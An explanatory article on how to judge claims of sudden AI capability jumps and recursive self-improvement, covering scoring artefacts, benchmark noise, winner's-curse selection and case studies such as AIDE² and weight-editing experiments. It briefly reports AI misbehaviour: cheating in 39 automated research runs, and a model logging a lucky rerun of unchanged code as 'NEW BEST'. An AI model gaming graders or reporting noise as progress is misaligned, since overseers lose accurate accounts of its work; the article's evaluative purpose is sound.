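# Sudden jumps in AI capability: how to judge claims of rapid self-improvement

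## What is being claimed when an AI is said to have suddenly improved itself?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea of an AI system that designs a better AI system, which in turn designs a better one. In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. As Conitzer (2026) remarks in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the idea stayed abstract until recently. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and research groups publish systems that edit their own software. Some of these systems have shown large gains within days. It is often unclear whether such a gain is self-improvement, because more ordinary causes, such as a flawed test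 or help from a stronger model, can produce the same rise in measured performance.

### Eight days against two years

A good example is AIDE², the company Weco AI's program for rewriting an AI research agent (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). The agent is software that uses a language model to write code, test it and try again until some measured result improves. Over eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and kept seven. The agent's average score on a set of AI engineering tasks, measured on data it could not see, rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which human engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

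"Eight days against two years" combines three claims: performance rose, it rose unusually fast, and the system caused the rise. The rise looks real, since the final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The speed is harder to judge. AIDE² started from a pared-down version of an agent that people had already built, so the eight days did not replace the two years. Two further runs of the same procedure also kept few rewrites, only two in one case and four in the other.

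The claim about the cause needs the most care. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited, which is why Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive. But the editor was always the same human-built production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it revised ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Both models stayed the same, and only the code around Gemini 3 Flash changed.

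### Models, training and scores

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what text it produces. Training sets those numbers. In the first and longest phase the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a quantity called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next: about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step the other way:

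new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

Training repeats this step many times. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can return to any of them later.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model writes whole answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. In mathematics and coding, the scorer can be a verifier, a program or person that marks an answer right or wrong. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with the shift in ability that many users noticed in early 2025.

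The scaffold, also called the harness, is the code around the finished model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A better scaffold can raise performance a good deal without changing the model's weights. In the Weco experiment, the original agent put its entire history into most requests to the model. The final version sent a summary instead, which was about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, so it could make more attempts for the same money when cost was the limit.

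A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and its score is only an estimate of ability. The tasks are a selection from the many that could have been included. A model's answers can vary between runs because it picks its words partly at random, with the random choices set by a number called the seed. The score also depends on the test conditions, such as the maximum length allowed for an answer.

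### A big gain from outside, a small one from within

That last condition mattered in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in November 2026. Researchers there let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

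This was a jump by any reasonable standard, but Astra caused it by editing Qwen's weights, and Qwen did not learn any mathematics. A Russian account of the work, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), explains that Qwen tended to repeat the same stretch of reasoning, so 93% of its answers hit the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to two layers of the network and changed 0.016% of the weights, after which 33.1% of answers hit the limit. The same approach produced no significant gain in mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeated itself.

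Two weeks later, a group led from the University of Illinois published an experiment that came closer to actual self-improvement. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the group gave a model its own 27 billion weights, graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace, and let it submit or withdraw an edit to itself. The model submitted three edits in the eight reported sessions under the main protocol. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems, each answered eight times. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. This experiment is better evidence of self-improvement than the earlier one, although its gain was smaller.

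Whether a rise is "unusually fast" also depends on the trend it is compared with, because a capability jump is a rise much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that the length of task that AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. Doubling every seven months gives a little over a threefold rise in a year, so an eightfold rise would count as a jump against that trend, but it is what doubling every four months predicts.

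Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that growth from 1 to 2 equals growth from 2 to 4 in percentage terms, but equals growth from 2 to 3 in units. Steady exponential growth therefore accelerates in units but not in percentages, so people who agree about every data point can still disagree about whether progress sped up.

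### Weak and strong self-improvement

AI companies do not agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any feedback from AI into the improvement of a model and others only AI that does the job fully autonomously, according to an Associated Press report, the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

In the weak sense, an AI system's output is used to make the next version. The Chinese company MiniMax probably meant something like this when it described its M2.7 model as "deeply participating in its own evolution" (quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*). Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes a better-documented case. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus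 4.8. In roughly 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas and arrived at a training method with about 2,400 examples, which brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus. People chose the problems, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results.

Weak self-improvement is not new. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that for years, developers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London says that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades. He thinks the hard part is the research needed to create a more powerful successor.

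Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the strong sense, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says in its essay that "we are not there yet". Many observers thought AI was still far from that point. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary on the Anthropic essay, contrasts agents that answer requests from human engineers with agents that would manage the whole project themselves.

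The strong sense requires both that no person takes part and that each round makes the next one better, but either condition can hold without the other. The Illinois model edited itself without human help during a session, yet one session did not improve the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement by whether the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and allows people to take part. By that definition, a growing share of AI labour does not by itself show that improvement is recursive. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-improvement, which raises a system's performance at its tasks, from recursive self-improvement, which also updates the procedure that does the improving.

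Srikanth and colleagues tested for this directly with what they call an ignition test. They had one of the improved agents edit in place of the human-built editor and compared the two, giving each three runs of 50 steps from the same starting agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built editor. The improved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built editor, but with three runs each the team judged the result inconclusive. It therefore remains open whether AIDE², which did produce a better research agent, also produced one that is better at improving agents.

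"No person in the loop" is also a matter of degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who checks the improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with people auditing the outcome, or nobody outside the system. Nearly all the work falls into the second group. Even the strongest versions keep some human influence. According to Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, Socher, whose company is trying to build such systems, describes an AI that has access to every stage of its own making, from training data onward, but still works towards goals that people set.

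Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is, and whether a case counts as self-improvement can depend on the answer. If the "self" includes Weco's editor, the edited agent and both language models, then the system improved a part of itself. But if the "self" is only the edited agent, an outside program with a stronger model improved it.

### The rival explanations

Given a sharp rise in a score, a careful judge would work through the possible causes in roughly this order:

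1. Measurement. The test, the grader or the time limit changed, or the scale makes steady progress look abrupt.
2. Chance. Results vary from seed to seed, and a developer who reports the best of many attempts partly reports luck.
3. Leaked answers or cheating. Test questions may sit in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Or the system may exploit the grader without doing the task, which they call reward hacking. Anthropic found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 automated research runs it monitored in its wider experiment.
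4. Ordinary training. With the learning rule, data source and budget all fixed, performance can still rise unevenly. The term for this course of change over training is learning dynamics.
5. Ability already present. A prompt, a tool or a light adjustment brings out what the model could do all along (elicitation). Qwen's looping is the clearest case here.
6. Outside sources. A person, an answer key, an automatic checker or a stronger model supplied information or judgment. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, belongs here.
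7. Self-improvement. Changes or training data that the system itself produced caused the gain.

There is little point in asking who caused a gain before establishing that ability rose at all. Checking for a rise is also easier, because re-marking a set of answers takes far less work than repeating a training run without its teacher. Self-improvement is the last explanation to consider, but it should not be accepted just because the others have been ruled out. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, sensibly calls a gain self-improvement only where a control lineage, a parallel line of versions for comparison, provides a baseline.

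One result can have several of these causes. Weco's final agent includes a patch to a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever a single one failed, so some of the higher grade may come from fixing the scoring. The shorter prompts probably made a real difference, and every rewrite passed through a grader that people had designed. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive the performance.

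For the same reason, a gain can come from both learning dynamics and outside intelligence. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the update rule changes the weights, and the verifier supplies information about which answers are right. The Qwen result required Astra to find the fault and a model with unused ability that the fault was suppressing. Gemma seems to have lacked such ability. When removing either factor would eliminate the gain, splitting the credit 60 to 40 has no clear meaning. An experimenter can still measure how much of the gain remains when one factor is missing.

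### One system, or a company's series of models

Such experiments are feasible on a single system. Researchers can return to a checkpoint, remove the teacher or the self-made data, and rerun the process with new seeds. Even so, Weco's team called the extra runs needed to settle the ignition test prohibitively expensive.

People also use the same words for a much larger claim, that a company's successive models are improving faster than before because earlier models help build later ones. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's 2026 without Claude for comparison, so the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The independent evaluator METR has since estimated how much of the company's acceleration came from AI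 assistance.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to state the company-scale claim exactly. The model treats the whole research operation, people included, as the system that improves, and defines a reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a small gain in AI capability would raise research productivity without bottlenecks, χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after bottlenecks such as human review and limited computing power, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. A value above 1 means the effects of a gain grow from one development cycle to the next, while a value below 1 means they fade.

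Some invented numbers show how this separates speed from self-amplification. Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and the same unit makes the next advance 4% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 / 4, or 0.75. If the company doubles its staff and computers, it advances faster, but in Burtsev's basic model R stays at 0.75. Another company could have an R just above 1 and, for some time, a progress curve indistinguishable from ordinary acceleration. A steep curve is thus neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. An observer would have to estimate the feedback and the growing difficulty separately, over several generations of models.

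## Can the way performance is measured create a jump?

A progress curve can also be steep because of how people score the system or draw the graph.

### From steady progress to a cliff

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a system gets credit only if all of them are right. If the system gets each step right with probability *p*, and an error at one step does not make errors at other steps more likely, then

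chance of solving the task = *p*²⁰

The system solves 12% of tasks when its accuracy per step is 90%, and 67% when its accuracy is 98%. Someone who counts only finished tasks would report that the success rate had more than quintupled, even though accuracy per step rose by eight percentage points.

Going from 90% to 98% is not a small improvement, since it cuts errors from one step in ten to one in fifty. But it can be a steady one. In this invented series, each version of a system makes half as many errors per step as the version before:

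| Version | Steps right | Average errors per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 0.25 | 78% |

Errors fell at the same rate throughout, but version 1 looks useless and version 3 solves more than a third of the tasks. Longer tasks delay the rise. With 100 steps, a system with 98% accuracy per step would solve only 13% of tasks. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the curves are often flatter in practice than the formula predicts.

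A cutoff can have the same effect on a single question. If there are two options, a model gets full marks once it gives the right one a probability above 50%, so a shift from 49% to 51% raises its mark from 0 to 1. One such change barely affects the average, but if many questions are about equally hard, their marks change at about the same time and the average jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that if ability means the chance that an underlying score exceeds a cutoff, ability can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. The faulty scoring script that AIDE² patched had accidentally created an all-or-nothing score.

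The rise in the success rate from 12% to 67% is real, and it matters a great deal to someone who needs a working program, because one with 18 of its 20 parts right is of little use. But the rise isn't evidence that anything sudden happened inside the system.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly over models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites an even sharper rise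 in three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that giving credit only for exactly correct answers could disguise gradual gains. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. They did not think the scoring method fully explained the sharp rises, because these also appeared on many classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit is a less obvious explanation.

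In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the choice of measure can create a jump, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many symbols one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance.

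The team then examined published claims of emergent abilities. More than 92% of those on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. When the team re-marked LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. The team could also create jumps by changing the metric. As small networks that reconstructed images grew, their error fell steadily, but when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

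These experiments are strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but much weaker evidence that it produces every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not ruling out genuine emergent abilities.

Du, Zeng and colleagues gave the main reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same text and compared them by loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. On the exam questions, this threshold remained under two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

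A continuous measure such as the Brier score can also mislead. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 by becoming less certain, without learning any of the answers. In Du and colleagues' experiment, Brier scores improved before the threshold but got no better than an uninformed guess. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have been of this kind.

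Still, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores rising gradually after the threshold. The format of the exam questions might also explain some of the effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last part of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions were 10% of the mix, some copies scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25% or more. Guessing earns 25%, so a model can gain 25 points just by learning to name an option. The copies still fell into two groups when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, which is a good reason to doubt that continuous measures always remove a jump.

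Researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the correct next word stayed tiny and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a less abrupt change, in which models' preference for grammatical sentences generally rose over the same stretch of training as their accuracy on grammar, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Average loss over all text can therefore fall steadily even when particular skills improve unevenly.

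As of late 2026, the dispute is not fully settled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Krakauer and colleagues do not count an abrupt rise in a score as emergence unless the network has also formed new, simpler internal representations. For a claim of self-improvement, a jump that still appears under a different metric is better evidence that something changed in the system, but it doesn't show who or what caused the change.

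### When the test conditions change

The dispute over metrics is about different ways of scoring the same answers. Often the system also answered under different conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This improvement did not come gradually with model size.

Extra attempts have a large and predictable effect. If a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

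1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A system that succeeds on 20% of single attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A developer who compares last year's single attempt with this year's best of five would report that the success rate more than tripled, even if the model had not changed. The gain is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Running tests can do that for code, but there may be no such check for an essay or a research plan.

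Limits on length can also affect scores. A model that runs out of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, before stating its result usually gets no marks, however good its reasoning was, so a larger token budget can raise its score. A longer context, which lets the model take in more text at once, may let a coding agent read a whole program instead of fragments. A new scaffold can let it run its code and read the error messages. All of these changes help users, but they need not change the model itself.

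If a system wrote its own better scaffold, as AIDE² did, the resulting gain may count as self-improvement. But if an engineer raised the token budget in the same week, some of the gain comes from the larger budget, and only a comparison of the old and new systems at the same token budget would show how much.

A badly run baseline does the most damage, because a reported gain is the difference between two scores and readers usually check only the later one closely. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, May 2025) re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the model's score before this training was well below the one reported by its developers or by standardised tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

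If a paper reports a rise from 40% to 60%, but a careful rerun gives the original model 57%, the gain shrinks from 20 points to 3. Such an error can be made in good faith. An untrained model may lose marks for putting its answer in the wrong place, and training can fix this within a few steps. The finding is especially relevant to self-improvement because some of the seven papers reported gains from rewards that contained no correct answers, such as a model's confidence in its own output. Those results had looked like models getting better at reasoning with almost no outside help.

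### Floors, ceilings and axes

Every test can measure progress only within a limited range. Guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, which is why Du and colleagues' models stayed near that level. A small test can also miss a low success rate. On a 100-question test, a model that would solve 0.5% of such problems has about a 60% chance of scoring zero. Near the top of the range, going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but adds only one point. If developers then move to a harder test, ordinary progress on it can look like a sudden acceleration after a plateau.

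Large gaps between the model sizes tested can also make progress look more sudden than it was. In the three-digit addition example, the step from 6 to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled the model's size and added 7 points. The step from 13 to 175 billion added 72 points, but it increased the size more than thirteenfold, with no model in between. The gains per doubling in size were about 6 and 19 points. Progress per doubling therefore sped up by a factor of about three, while the raw gains differ by a factor of about ten.

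There is also no single correct horizontal axis. A model trained with far more computing power than its predecessor may look like a jump when performance is plotted by release date, but lie on the old trend when it is plotted by computing power. The choice of vertical axis can even reverse the impression a graph gives. In the invented series of five versions, the gains in percentage points are largest in the middle, but on a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios take up equal space, they shrink from the start.

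### Checking a reported jump

The easiest check is to plot a continuous measure next to the headline score, such as the probability of the right answer, the share of steps completed, or the number of corrections needed. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a more demanding version: fit a curve to the continuous measure before the jump, predict where it should cross the threshold, and compare the prediction with what happened. If accuracy per step was already on course to reach 98%, a 67% success rate on the 20-step task needs no further explanation, but a 90% success rate would need one.

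A second check is to rerun the old system under the new conditions. Say the old system scored 40% last year and the new one scores 70% with more attempts and a better scaffold. If the old system reaches 62% with the same advantages, 22 of the 30 points did not require a new system. Testing the new system under the old conditions is also useful, because some methods help only certain models. Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

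A jump on several benchmarks is stronger evidence than a jump on one, particularly if the benchmarks use different formats and graders. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and results for about ten model families, so anyone who searches through the combinations will probably find a few jumps by chance. Breaking down the scores within a benchmark also helps, because, as Zhao's monograph describes, an average over easy and hard questions can mislead. If scores on the easy half fall from 60% to 50% while scores on the hard half rise from 10% to 20%, the average stays at 35%. When the hard half then reaches 40%, the average suddenly starts to climb, although the hard half had been improving all along. A rise across many different tests is hard to attribute to any one grader, but a bigger token budget could still raise all the scores.

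## Could the jump be luck?

A score can also rise by chance, even if nobody has changed the test, the conditions or the system. It depends partly on which questions were chosen for the test, which answers were sampled from the model and, if training produced the new version, which random seed the training run used.

### How far a score can move by chance

On a test with right and wrong answers, a model's true success rate is the share of all such questions that it would get right. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from that rate:

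standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a test score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the true success rate and *n* is the number of questions. At 50% on 30 questions, this is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and roughly a third of scores on such tests would differ from the true rate by more than that. The error shrinks slowly as the test grows. With 500 questions it is still 2.2 points, and halving that takes 2,000 questions.

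A difference between two scores is less certain than either score because it combines the errors in both. If the old and new systems answer separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, and a gap must be about 25 points to meet the usual 95% standard. A rise from 40% to 60% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that anything improved.

The formula combines luck in which questions are chosen with luck in how the model answers them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures the two separately. A model that always solves half of all questions and never solves the other half gets the same score every time it repeats a test, but a new set of 30 questions could easily move that score by 10 points. If another model has a 50% chance of solving each question, all the variation comes from its answers. Both models' scores have a standard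 error of 9 points on 30 questions. Averaging many answers to each question reduces only the luck in the answers, while adding questions reduces both kinds.

Wang recommends giving both systems the same questions and comparing them question by question, because this cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation if their answers are not paired this way. Pairing them and averaging many answers reduces that to 2 to 4 points. The Illinois experiment, in which a model edited its own weights, used the same 490 problems before and after and took eight answers to each. Even without pairing or averaging, the standard error of the difference would have been about 3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain of 6.6 points, although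 the gain came from the best of three edits.

### What happens when researchers repeat the test

Many claims about reasoning models have relied on much smaller tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, and they varied most on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems.

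The team then retested published models on standardised hardware and software, with suitable settings for each model and ten runs on the smallest tests. Several were versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. The original R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. The formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for a model with that average. Much of the difference probably arises because all ten runs used the same problems, so they measured chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems. A developer who judges uncertainty from reruns alone will therefore underestimate it.

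Some of the claimed gains disappeared. Reported improvements for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, with no significant improvement over the original model, R1-Distill. FastCuRL, another version of R1-Distill, reached 36.3% but showed no significant gain on the 2025 problems. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly on R1-Distill across tests. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 problems and 30.3% on the 2025 problems, compared with the original's 22.3% in 2025. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains in models that had not already learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, and so did training on worked solutions from larger models.

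Tests of agents are often larger, but each task involves many steps, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, with one combination ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%.

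Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation, partly because servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how this variation can look like learning. They tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, without changing its weights between tests, and took one answer to each problem at temperature 0. The model appeared to have learned six problems and lost nine. When they instead judged each problem by 128 sampled answers, only one problem appeared to change.

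The computers that run the tests can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The company kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the limits on computing resources such as memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores did not change significantly. Beyond that, agents could use tools that needed more resources and solve tasks they had failed before.

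This is strictly a change in test conditions, but an outsider who doesn't know the limits can't tell it from luck. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the two setups are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0.

### Choosing the best of many versions

None of these effects would usually produce a jump of 15 or 20 points on a test with hundreds of questions. Selecting the best of many results can make the problem much worse. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions of a system, each with a 50% chance of solving any question, and tests them all on 30 questions. Each version's score has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version's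 expected score is about 67%, which is 17 points too high. With 100 versions, the expected error rises to 23 points.

If the developer tests the winner again on new questions, its expected score is 50%. Statisticians call this drop from the first score regression to the mean. The first score was high mainly because the developer chose the version with the luckiest result, so the drop doesn't mean the system has lost any ability.

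In practice, some versions really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true differences and the errors are roughly normal, and the errors are independent, then

expected true lead = measured lead × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where the leads are over the average version, *s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true success rates, and *e* is the standard error of one score. Suppose *s* is 5 points. On a 30-question test, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 2 points better. On a 500-question test, the same measured lead would suggest a true lead of about 8 points.

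In every round, many self-improvement loops propose changes, test them and keep whichever scores best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this inflates scores, using Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version. When the loop chose between versions on 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

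One misleading result came from a task in which a small model sorted bank customers' queries by topic. In loops with 16 questions, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6. After the first round, most rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs made the instructions worse. Under these conditions, a loop can adopt one harmful change after another while its reported score rises every time.

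An inflated gain can still be partly real. When GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, used 16 questions to choose between versions, the reported gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, and the true gain was 19.2. A lucky score may also hold a loop back, because a truly better version has to beat it. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, but none reliably improved the final result. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

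Some systems have partial safeguards against lucky results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests its versions on progressively larger sets of tasks. Weco also checked AIDE² on four separate benchmarks.

A model can also mistake luck for improvement when it runs its own experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code. It gave many of these runs names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". The model recorded a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds in its notes, but it logged a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

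That run was 1.4% faster than the typical one, or about two standard deviations. If the errors were normal and independent, 100 runs of unchanged code would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one result that good. The notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement". Anthropic presented the episode as one of several in which the model fell short of the company's researchers. An automated research loop that accepted such a record would have counted it as progress even though the code was no faster.

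### Lucky training runs

Retesting a model detects a lucky score but not a lucky training run. If a favourable random seed produced a better model, that model will keep doing well because its ability is real. It would still be a mistake to credit the training method with the gain, which the next run may not reproduce.

The random seed makes only a modest difference on most measures, but on some tasks it determines whether a model has an ability at all. Zhao and colleagues, whose 80 copies of a small Qwen model split into two groups, found the same pattern in networks they trained from scratch. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, even though networks of the same size differed only in their seeds.

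In another experiment, 80 networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the rules gave different questions, most of the larger networks scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

As the adding networks grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a jump when the chance of success has risen only a little. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises from 30% for the old model to 50% for the new one. There is then a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that the old model will fail and the new one succeed, which would make the skill seem to have appeared with the new model.

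Luck also affects when an ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the research model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different points in different runs, and never appeared in some runs of the smaller models. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models generally learned the task earlier. This suggests that the seed matters most when a model is only just big enough for a task. It is hard to know whether seeds matter as much for the largest commercial models, because training many copies of one would be prohibitively expensive.

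Chance in training can also affect whether a self-improvement method appears to help or harm. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers that matched its majority vote, and repeated the training with different seeds. In one run, the model lost the ability to solve about half as many problems as it learned to solve, and in another, about one and a half times as many. Task order can matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a 2026 re-evaluation of agents that keep written notes on earlier tasks, found that performance fell by 4.5% when the tasks were shuffled, instead of improving by the expected 1.5%.

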